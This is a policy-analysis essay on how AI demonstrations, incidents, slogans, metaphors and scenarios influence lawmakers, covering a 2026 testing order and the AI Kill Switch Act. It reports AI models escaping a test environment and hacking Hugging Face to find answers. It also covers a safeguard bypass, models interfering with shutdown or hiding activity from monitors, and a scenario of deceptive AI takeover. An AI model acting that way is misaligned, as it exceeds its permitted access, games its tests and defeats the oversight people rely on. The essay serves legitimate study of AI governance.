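Nearly everything else known about that day comes from anonymous sources. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) cites such sources as saying that three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, an investor who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March. A Washington Post report, reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), says Trump's calls with Musk and Zuckerberg took place on Thursday afternoon, after an initial decision to postpone. Musk said publicly that he and Trump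 had talked only after the decision, and that he "didn't know what was in the order".

Sacks's part is better supported, because several accounts agree on it. The Post's sources said that officials had gone through the draft with Sacks earlier that week and that he was willing to accept it, though he wanted a shorter testing period. Sacks then told Trump that a voluntary review could become compulsory in practice, slow even small updates and give a later administration something to abuse. The drafters had replies to all of this, for instance that 90 days was a maximum and that the order wouldn't bind a later president anyway. But one of Axios's sources gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, Sacks may have been giving Trump reasons for something he already wanted to do.

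Trump signed an order on 2 June, 12 days after the postponement. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the text as nearly identical to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable differences: the 90 days became 30, and the Commerce secretary joined the officials whom the testers must consult. The 30 days come before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", according to the official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Just Security notes that press reports wrongly described a 30-day review before release to the public.

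A source for Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* also credited Sacks with keeping the framework voluntary. The framework was already voluntary in the draft that Trump refused to sign, so either Sacks had won that point earlier or it was never at risk.

The alarm over Mythos probably helped persuade an administration that disliked AI rules to set up a testing process, and the late calls probably delayed that process by 12 days and cut its maximum testing time by two-thirds. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to be Vance's counsel, thinks Sacks may have won a battle and lost the war. That seems about right for the text, but it may understate the practical loss, because 30 days is little time to test a model thoroughly and fix what the tests find, and companies don't have to offer any time at all.

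Sacks was one of several influences in those weeks. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had favoured the voluntary system, and that more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including Steve Bannon, had written to demand tests before release. Any of this could have helped revive the order. The case suggests that alarming an official in April wasn't enough to protect the text in May, and that the people who wanted 90 days also needed someone who could reach the president on the morning of the signing.

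### One reported bypass

Ten days after the order, the government went much further. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to Tom's Hardware.

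A demonstration may have prompted the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details, but that it understood someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the technique and found that it exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass.

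If this is accurate, the government went further in days in response to one narrow example than it had in two months of general alarm about Mythos. But Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to play the example down, and because the letter gave no details, outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's account against it. The government could move this fast partly because Commerce already had a legal power it could use without a company's agreement, whereas the June order had only invited companies to participate.

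### Ted Lieu and the kill switch bill

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, is the clearest case of a legislator who wanted concrete harms identified. He was openly alarmed by frontier models in 2023, but by 2024 he was asking what harm a law would stop. On 23 July 2026, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), described the danger as "no longer theoretical".

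The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to be able to restrict, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. After such an incident, the Homeland Security secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The bill's list of serious incidents includes a system interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its activity from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through behaviour nobody intended. A company that disobeyed an order could pay up to $20 million a day.

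Two days before the announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a restricted environment during an internal cybersecurity test. They had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' normal restrictions for the test. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but saw no sign that it had altered any public models.

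The Hugging Face break-in looks like the concrete harm Lieu had asked for in 2024, but it can't have caused Lieu and Moran to write the bill unless one of them heard about it privately. The draft is dated 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI named its own models on 21 July, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

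In June, Moran had also introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had presented a very different plan for similar risks less than two months earlier. Congress therefore already had proposals when the incident happened, and the incident's first effect there was to give their sponsors an example, as usually happens in a policy window.

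The June action against Anthropic is a more plausible cause, because it came a month before the draft. In an August article, *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) argues that the action forced officials to improvise with a trade law that offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. By pointing to this gap in the law, Lieu answers the 2024 question fairly directly. But Lieu could also point to a poll in which 86% of voters supported the requirement, and to the backing of several advocacy groups, including ControlAI. The public evidence doesn't show how much each of these influenced the draft.

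It isn't clear that Lieu changed his mind much. He had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before most legislators had heard of the idea. His 2024 remark may have been a real request for evidence, or a polite way to put off a bill that had no chance at the time. A legislator who was worried throughout would also have waited for an example that colleagues would accept.

Incidents have at least kept the bill in the news. By 6 August, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had hacked other companies during tests, and Lieu told CNBC that these cases made the bill more urgent. In late November, Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass the bill before newly elected members take their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

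The bill might not apply to the incident its sponsors cite. Its list of incidents excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI models were taking a test, so Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical event wouldn't appear to trigger the emergency power. That conclusion is open to dispute because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would probably rely on that phrase. An analyst could offer Lieu's office a one-line fix that ends the exemption when a system gets out of the test environment.

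### What an example leaves out

A successful demonstration shows that something can happen but gives almost no evidence of how often. Suppose the invented model that broke into a company network seven times in ten has a weaker rival that succeeds one time in ten. A presenter who records ten attempts with each and plays only the best will almost certainly have a success from the stronger model, and has about a 65% chance of one from the weaker model that would look the same. A single live attempt with no retries is better evidence, because the stronger model is seven times as likely to succeed. Letting the audience choose the task, as NCITE did, also makes it harder to show only what works. The simplest remedy is to report the number of attempts and failures.

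Retelling an incident can also leave out the conditions under which it happened. Lieu's August article explains that the OpenAI models were taking a test and meant no harm, but doesn't mention that OpenAI had reduced their restrictions. It also concludes from the incident that advanced models "will stop at nothing to complete a task". One escape, even taken together with the similar cases from Anthropic and Meta, can't support a claim about how models generally behave.

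Presenters may also gain from what they show. When Anthropic demonstrated Mythos in May, it was in a legal dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and members asked whether this affected agencies' use of its models. The aide's conclusion, that agencies should have the most advanced models, was also good for Anthropic's business. This is a reason to look for independent evidence, though it doesn't make the demonstration misleading.

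*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the most useful independent check on Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a leap both in finding software flaws and in exploiting them. Epoch reviewed the public evidence and found it strong for exploiting flaws. It combined about 15 sets of tests, mostly of this skill, and put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

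The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for the search. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks Mythos's real advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, based on the British government's tests, also calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

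According to the aide, members of the House committee watched Mythos find flaws and reason about them, which is closer to the skill for which Epoch found weaker evidence of a leap. Anyone who had never seen an older model attempt the same task couldn't tell how much of this was new, so running one alongside Mythos would have helped. Epoch still concluded that the claims were more than hype, so officials were right to take Mythos seriously in April. But Epoch's review came out on 11 June, nine days after Trump signed the order.

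A vivid example can lead officials to regulate the risk they saw and neglect others. The June order followed a scare about hacking, and the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers based on their "advanced cyber capabilities" alone. The order wouldn't cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon. Officials may have had other reasons to start with hacking, such as the government's long experience of defending its own networks.

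The Kill Switch Act has a different gap. Lieu told CNBC that it wouldn't currently affect open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers. He called these a difficult problem because a company can't take a model back once its weights are released. The altered models that frightened House members in April were easy to get. If they were open-weight, as seems likely, a shutdown order to the original developer wouldn't affect the copies.

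## Short statements, slogans and comparisons

Most legislators never see a demonstration of an AI system, and those who do can't easily show it to a colleague. A short phrase is easier to pass on, and it spreads among politicians if they can recall it without notes, repeat it accurately and defend it against objections. García Martínez found that British parliamentarians wanted to be able to explain AI risk to constituents and colleagues, not just understand it themselves. A dense argument could persuade them during a briefing, but they might soon forget it, and people are reluctant to speak about an argument they can't recall.

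Short statements are easier to remember, but the writer has usually cut the reasons needed to defend them. A politician who repeats a good line on television but can't answer the first question about it may be worse off than one who said nothing.

### "AI is grown, not built"

García Martínez cites "AI is grown, not built" as one example of a memorable line. It comes from *The Compendium* (2024), an account of the dangers of AI by Connor Leahy and colleagues. Engineers write ordinary software line by line and have to understand roughly how it works. The developers of a language model write a training procedure, which adjusts a huge set of numbers until the model gets good at predicting its data. Nobody writes the abilities that result, and inspecting the numbers reveals little about how the model reaches an answer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed on a podcast that people understand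 "maybe" 3% of how these systems work.

The slogan corrects the common misconception that a company whose model misbehaves can find the faulty line of code and fix it.

But the word "grown" also makes the result sound like something that happened to the company. Developers choose the data, set the training goals, correct the model's behaviour afterwards and decide when to release it. The slogan doesn't help a legislator who wants to hold them responsible for those choices. It doesn't show that AI is dangerous either, since farmers grew wheat for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. Even if nobody fully understands AI, the claim that it could escape our control needs a further argument about what models can do and what they are likely to pursue, and the case for a law needs another.

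### One sentence and 350 signatures

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the most successful short statement about AI risk, a 22-word sentence now usually called the Statement on AI Risk. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other risks on that scale.

Two months before the statement, a longer letter had called for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed that letter, but few came from the leading AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that the new sentence was short so that experts who disagreed about the exact risks and remedies could all sign it. He said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would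 have diluted the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He also feared that people would object to small details in a longer text (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They included Sam Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes as the two most cited computer scientists. No leaders from Meta signed. The organisers seem to have mainly wanted to make the subject respectable. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the statement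 should "open up discussion".

The statement persuaded people mainly because of who had signed it. García Martínez contrasts two ways of raising extinction risk with a parliamentarian. If a campaigner says that AI poses such a risk, the parliamentarian asks how, and the campaigner has to prove it. If the campaigner instead says that Nobel Prize winners and the heads of AI companies have called for action on the risk, and hands over the list, the parliamentarian reads it and sometimes remarks that even Bill Gates signed. The campaigner can then explain what worries these people. ControlAI, whose own statement more than 100 parliamentarians have signed, opens its briefings the second way.

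Some parliamentarians object that company heads exaggerate AI's power in order to attract investors. Meyer similarly argued at the time that the sentence flattered the technology and committed its makers to nothing. García Martínez replies that many signatories have no company to promote, that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly. This is a fair answer to the charge of hype, but it doesn't show that the signatories are right. Nor does it show what share of experts agree with them, because a list of signatures doesn't include those who declined. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed at the launch.

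### What leaders did with the sentence

In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the whole statement to the European Parliament in the *2023 State of the Union Address*. She went on to urge the quick adoption of the EU's AI Act and to propose a global scientific panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC (von der Leyen, 2023). Six weeks later, the British prime minister quoted the same sentence in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, but said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" (Sunak, 2023). He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand, and announced a government institute to test models instead.

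The statement is therefore compatible with both writing a comprehensive law and deliberately choosing not to write one. Von der Leyen's use of it looks symbolic in Weiss's sense, because the Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before the statement appeared. Sunak's case is less clear. His institute was new, and he argued that leaders had a duty to act when the technology's own developers gave such warnings. But he was also publishing the government's analysis of the risks, with an assessment by the intelligence agencies, so the statement may only have helped him explain a decision he had made for other reasons.

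The two leaders did agree on one proposal, an expert panel inspired by the IPCC, and Sunak's version led to the International AI Safety Report. When a statement doesn't name a policy, commissioning more research is probably the easiest one to attach to it, because it doesn't commit anyone to a view about how large the risk is.

Even this short sentence changed as people repeated it. The original asks governments to give extinction risk a similar kind of priority to nuclear war, but the Center's own press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the size of the risk. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) made the same change to Sunak's remarks, although he had said that some experts thought extinction would never happen and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it now. An AFP report of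 von der Leyen's speech, printed in The Peninsula, cut the words about extinction, so that experts had warned that "AI should be a global priority", which a reader could take as advice to invest in AI.

The statement also leaves out what experts argue about. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on a popular podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and in 82% of the pairs the two conclusions contradicted each other. The disagreements came mostly from different forecasts and different beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a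 failure. People who disagree on these points could sign the statement because it contains no forecasts or claims about cause and effect. A legislator needs both to choose between a licensing law and a research grant.

The original statement proposed no policy, so ControlAI wrote a new one that calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A signature on the new statement means more, but heads of AI companies who signed the original might not sign it.

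### How comparisons suggest policies

Politicians also make sense of AI by comparing it with something they already know how to govern. *AI is Like…*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 such comparisons. It sorts them by whether they describe what AI is (a black box), how it works (autocomplete), how people relate to it (a tool), what it is used for (a weapon) or what side effects it has (pollution). Each comparison draws attention to some problems and legal powers and away from others. When the US military began calling the internet "cyberspace", for instance, the term framed it as a domain of conflict like land or sea, which supported the creation of a military Cyber Command.

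A metaphor on its own probably has a modest effect. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which some people read about crime described as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The "virus" readers emphasized public health measures more, but most of them still preferred law and order. A metaphor can matter much more when an institution adopts it and builds on it for years, as with cyberspace.

#### The race with China

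Describing AI as a race makes it seem natural to fund data centres, speed up permits, deny China advanced chips and avoid any rule that slows American companies. In May 2026, President Trump gave the lead over China as a reason for postponing the order on testing frontier models. IBM, Meta and their allies had used the same argument against strict safety rules in 2024. The comparison has some basis, because the two countries do compete for military and commercial advantage, and a rule that delayed only American developers would put the United States at some disadvantage.

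But a race has a finish line, and people who use this comparison rarely explain what finishing would mean. Unlike a runner's fall, which mostly hurts only the runner, a model that escapes its developer's control could do damage in both countries, whoever built it. The leader in AI can also help the follower advance, through published research and models that anyone can download or that spies steal. The European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* warns that such language stresses competition at the expense of cooperation. An analyst who can't avoid the comparison can still use it, for instance by arguing that a company with poor security is helping its rival win.

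"Small yard, high fence" is a more careful slogan from the same contest. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used it for strict export controls on a few militarily important technologies, combined with open trade in the rest. Unlike "race", it implies that the policy has a limit, but it doesn't specify where that limit is. The administration widened its chip controls more than once, and critics complained that the yard kept growing. They could use the slogan against the government because officials had promised a small yard.

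#### Drugs, aircraft and bridges

Calls for "a Food and Drug Administration for AI", one of several such comparisons quoted by the Rockefeller Foundation, make a different set of policies look natural. Developers would have to prove a model was safe before selling it, and a regulator could refuse permission. As García Martínez sets out the argument, AI is comparable to other high-risk industries, which must meet strict safety standards, so AI should too. An opponent has to argue either that the existing standards are excessive or that AI is different. Few politicians want to defend untested drugs, so most of the serious argument is about whether AI is different.

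Approving AI models would differ from approving drugs in at least two ways. First, a drug trial tests a set dose for a particular disease, with a measure of success that the researchers choose in advance. A general AI model has thousands of uses, including some that its developer never considered, so a regulator would first have to decide what it must be safe for. Second, drug approval mainly protects the public from products on sale, but AI models can cause harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, which a rule that applied only at release would not have covered. Maas makes the same criticism of treating AI as a "product", which fits existing safety law but misses risks during development.

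Aircraft and bridges are a worse match. Engineers can calculate the load on a bridge because they understand how its parts behave, and "AI is grown, not built" is precisely the claim that nobody understands models in this way. A campaigner who uses both lines is asking for a proof that, on the campaigner's own account, nobody may be able to supply. That could be an argument for banning such models until somebody can, but a legislator should know this before adopting the comparison. Drugs avoid part of the problem, because regulators approve some whose mechanism nobody fully understands, on the strength of trials. (García Martínez mentions a more ordinary danger, that the parliamentarian will want to talk about bridges.)

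#### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear comparison suggests inspectors, treaties and control of dangerous materials. Altman and two colleagues proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency in the same month as the 2023 statement. The comparison fits advanced chips best because, like enriched uranium, they are physical, hard to make and available from few suppliers. Models themselves are much less like nuclear material, since anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them at almost no cost, and most models belong to private companies with mostly civilian customers. Governments also knew that atomic bombs worked by the time they negotiated over them, whereas the podcast guests whose arguments Koçak and colleagues analysed disagree about whether people can keep advanced AI under control.

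The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reports Maas's advice that officials ask what a comparison hides and which others would fit. An analyst can help them do this by offering a second comparison alongside the first. An official who hears that AI needs trials like those for drugs, and also inspectors like those for nuclear facilities, will at least notice that the two comparisons call for different laws.

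### Which frames Congress uses

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, measured three frames, which could overlap, in 1,477 posts about AI that members of Congress made on Twitter from 2017 to 2019. About 28% mentioned innovation, 28% ethics and 13% competition with other countries. Among 4.9 million posts by the public, 19% mentioned innovation, 5% ethics and 4% competition, so members' posts mentioned ethics much more often than the public's did.

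Schiff then tested whether shifts in what the public posted came before similar shifts in Congress. When the public paid more attention to AI, members of Congress tended to follow, and this was the strongest link among the public, Congress and the news media. But it held only for AI in general and its economic side, not for ethics. Schiff cautions that this kind of analysis gives only limited evidence of cause, since the same events may have prompted both groups.

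Posts also take little effort to write. Schiff's dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, concludes that policy debates gave ethics more attention than before but often treated it superficially, as part of a concern with innovation or geopolitical competition. That would explain how ethics could be so common in posts without setting the direction of policy. It also fits the email experiment in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), which found that ethical and economic framings engaged state legislators equally. All this evidence predates ChatGPT, and AI safety and the race with China have probably both become more prominent since.

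### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

When the 2023 statement appeared, the linguist Emily Bender replied that people should worry about the real harms companies were already doing in the name of AI. Many critics share her fear that talk of extinction draws concern away from bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Everyone then rated various outcomes.

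The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms, and in the first study they slightly increased it. The best evidence that they distract from present harms came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This effect narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the third and largest study, where participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, likewise argues that nearby harms such as job losses raise public concern more effectively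 than extinction does.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the fear, but their participants were members of the public, not legislators. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a committee with time for one AI hearing has to choose, and a minister with a fixed budget can't fund two institutes with the same money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which doesn't show what happens to official agendas, funding or regulators' attention. Distraction is more plausible in governments than among the public because governments can concentrate on so few issues at once, but nobody seems to have measured it.

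### "Human control"

By late 2026, world leaders seemed to agree on the phrase "human control". Xi Jinping used it at the White House on 24 September while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). When the two met again in Shenzhen in November, China said in its account of the talks that the countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

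The American account was narrower. On 20 November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI", according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). In the same interview he said such systems should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026). "SI" stands for superintelligence, but the Trump administration uses it for advanced AI in general. Readers who know only the research definition might conclude that the agreement covers no system that clearly exists.

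These versions would require different things. Keeping all AI under human control would cover a bank's software and a company's research models as well as weapons, while Bessent's wording covers only armed forces. An officer who has four seconds to approve a target is "involved" in the decision but hardly controls it. "Any military decisions" includes a drone strike on one truck, which "major military actions" might not cover.

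The two sides use the same words, but there is little sign that they share a policy. The day before Bessent spoke, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

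The same vagueness makes the phrase useful for building coalitions. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, has the support of the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and Pause AI. Maas observes that ambiguous terms often help in this way, because people can support a common programme without agreeing on their reasons. The disagreement returns when somebody has to draft the text, so these groups would probably struggle to agree on a bill.

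The November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, was more precise. It covers one decision, and it is clear what would violate it, though outsiders would have trouble checking. Analysts could try to make the 2026 wording as specific by proposing which decisions that wording covers, how long the person has to decide, what information they see and whether they can refuse without penalty.

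## Stories and scenarios

The 2023 statement on extinction risk contained no forecasts or claims about cause and effect, but a story about AI risk needs both. Its writer has to decide how the harm happens, who could have stopped it and sometimes the month it occurs. These details give officials more to consider but also make the story more likely to be wrong.

### A test on 7,300 legislative offices

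The email experiment by Schiff and Schiff that found ethical and economic framings equally engaging is also the most direct test of stories in AI policy. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email webinar invitations to about 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six emails.

Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others gave neutral, factual information about AI with a link to a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each kind came in an ethical and an economic version. The economic stories included growing competition between the United States and China, which is hardly a story in the ordinary sense, so "narrative" covers different kinds of content here.

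Stories increased engagement by 34% over the control emails, and expert information by 28%. Engagement meant clicking a link to more material, registering for the webinar, or attending it.

These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices respond to a plain email. If, for example, 5% do and each of the three groups had about 2,430 offices, the control emails would engage about 122 offices, expert information 156 and stories 163. Chance alone would often produce a difference larger than the seven offices between stories and expert information. Schiff and Schiff therefore conclude that stories were as effective as expert information.

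The result contradicts the common beliefs that legislators need expert facts above all on a technical subject and that stories always beat facts. But the control email contained almost nothing about AI, so the experiment mainly shows that offices prefer some substance to an introduction. It also can't show what anyone concluded. A legislator who clicked on the Williams story might have decided to restrict facial recognition, buy better software or do nothing, and the researchers didn't measure votes or bills.

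Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with little experience of AI policy. In their account for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures that most need outside information may be the least able to respond to it. An email about AI also had much less competition in 2021 than it would now.

### Whose story it is

Another set of trials, on drug and alcohol use, found that some stories make an email less effective. Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, describes five randomised trials by Elizabeth Long and colleagues at Penn State. In each trial, the researchers sent between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to state and federal policymakers who had already championed the subject. All the emails offered a fact sheet, and some added a personal story.

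In the first two trials, senders described their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it, and significantly more recipients clicked on the fact sheet. In the later trials, senders told someone else's story, and recipients opened the emails, answered them, and clicked on the fact sheet less often. Long suggests that such stories may seem inauthentic.

This seems to conflict with the AI experiment, because the arrest of Robert Williams was someone else's story too. The different control groups probably explain much of the conflict. Long's control email already included a fact sheet, so those trials measured the effect of adding a story to information. The closest equivalent in the AI experiment is the gap between 34% and 28%, which suggests that choosing a story over information made little difference there either.

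The recipients also differed. A legislator who has worked on addiction for years has probably heard many stories like the one in the email, while most state legislators in 2021 had probably never heard of a wrongful arrest caused by software. A think tank that describes a publicly reported case also claims no personal connection to it, so it is less likely to seem inauthentic.

Few AI researchers can say that AI has harmed them, but they can say why they study it, and the successful emails included stories about such reasons. Someone who tests models for hacking skills could describe the first time they watched one break into a network.

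More engagement doesn't necessarily mean more support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies, and an advocate who counted only clicks might not notice that loss.

Experiments on the public also suggest that a story can make a risk feel close without changing what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), American adults used an AI system to help write stories about their own lives after a policy failure. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the main group imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In the other, with 894 people, the main group imagined a cyberattack on satellites.

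Writing their own story, rather than reading an expert's, made the risk feel closer to participants by about the same amount in both experiments (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But it raised support for the relevant policies by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security and only 0.16 for science funding. People who already knew about science funding hardly changed their policy views. This resembles the policy brief trial, in which readers without an opinion were the easiest to influence. If legislators react similarly, a vivid story about an unfamiliar AI risk is more likely to change their position than one about a risk they have already debated.

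### Two book-length forecasts

A scenario is a detailed story of how the future could unfold, offered as a forecast or a planning aid. The two best-known AI scenarios came from former OpenAI employees, and both far exceed the length usually recommended for policy briefs.

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Most of its roughly 165 pages are argument. He extends past trends in computing power and efficiency to conclude that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027, then describes how automated research might quickly produce superintelligence. In later chapters, he urges the United States to protect its AI laboratories from Chinese spies and predicts a government project to build superintelligence. He also explained the argument in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that lasted more than four hours.

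Known readers of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" include Ivanka Trump, who had no government post at the time. Five months after the essay appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI with human-level abilities. The timing suggests, but doesn't establish, that the commissioners got the idea from Aschenbrenner.

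The second scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is much more of a story. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, as its AI agents speed up its research. In February 2027 China steals one of its models. Later that year OpenBrain finds evidence that a newer model is deceiving its developers, and a committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to slow down or keep racing China. Readers can choose either ending. If the committee keeps racing, AI takes over and wipes out humanity. If it slows down, researchers make the AI obey, but a very small group ends up controlling it.

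Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, said in an interview with Sun (2025), *forecasts vs. fiction*, that five people worked on it full time for more than half a year. They wrote one period at a time, and when they reached the strangest parts of 2027 they played war games to see what governments and companies might do. In one game, players had superhuman AI invent a reliable lie detector. The detector made a treaty between the United States and China easier to verify, but the president also used it to test officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo hadn't thought of any of this before the game, so a scenario can teach its authors something even if no official reads it.

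More than 100 people, including congressional staffers and think tank employees in Washington, commented on a draft. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, then rewrote the text several times to make it more entertaining. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit him with the fun parts of the story.

The scenario's website had about a million visitors in the first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that made a video version. Video adaptations have had millions of views. The original has research supplements with forecasts of computing power, timelines and security, so someone who watches a half-hour summary can then check an assumption. Probably few do, given that few readers of the three-page policy brief went on to read the full study.

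### What Vance took from it

Vice President JD Vance has almost certainly read AI 2027, which makes him its most senior known reader. On 15 May 2025 the New York Times published the columnist Ross Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. When Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome later that month, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name the paper, and he hadn't listened to the podcast.

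Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know. If America paused and China didn't, he said, Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

Three months after his summit speech against heavy regulation, Vance treated loss of control as a serious question and didn't rule out a pause. In *AI #117*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered this answer much better than expected. He took it as an opening position that Vance might support a pause if it was necessary and China joined in.

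On a less favourable reading, Vance missed the point of the story. Its better ending begins when America slows down while China keeps going. America can do this because it has far more computing power, and because China's most advanced AI turns out to be dangerous to China as well. Vance raised the objection that this ending tries to answer. Critics of the scenario think its thriller plot of spies and stolen models encourages readers to see China as the main danger. But Vance and most of Washington already saw AI as a race, so the scenario can't have given him the idea.

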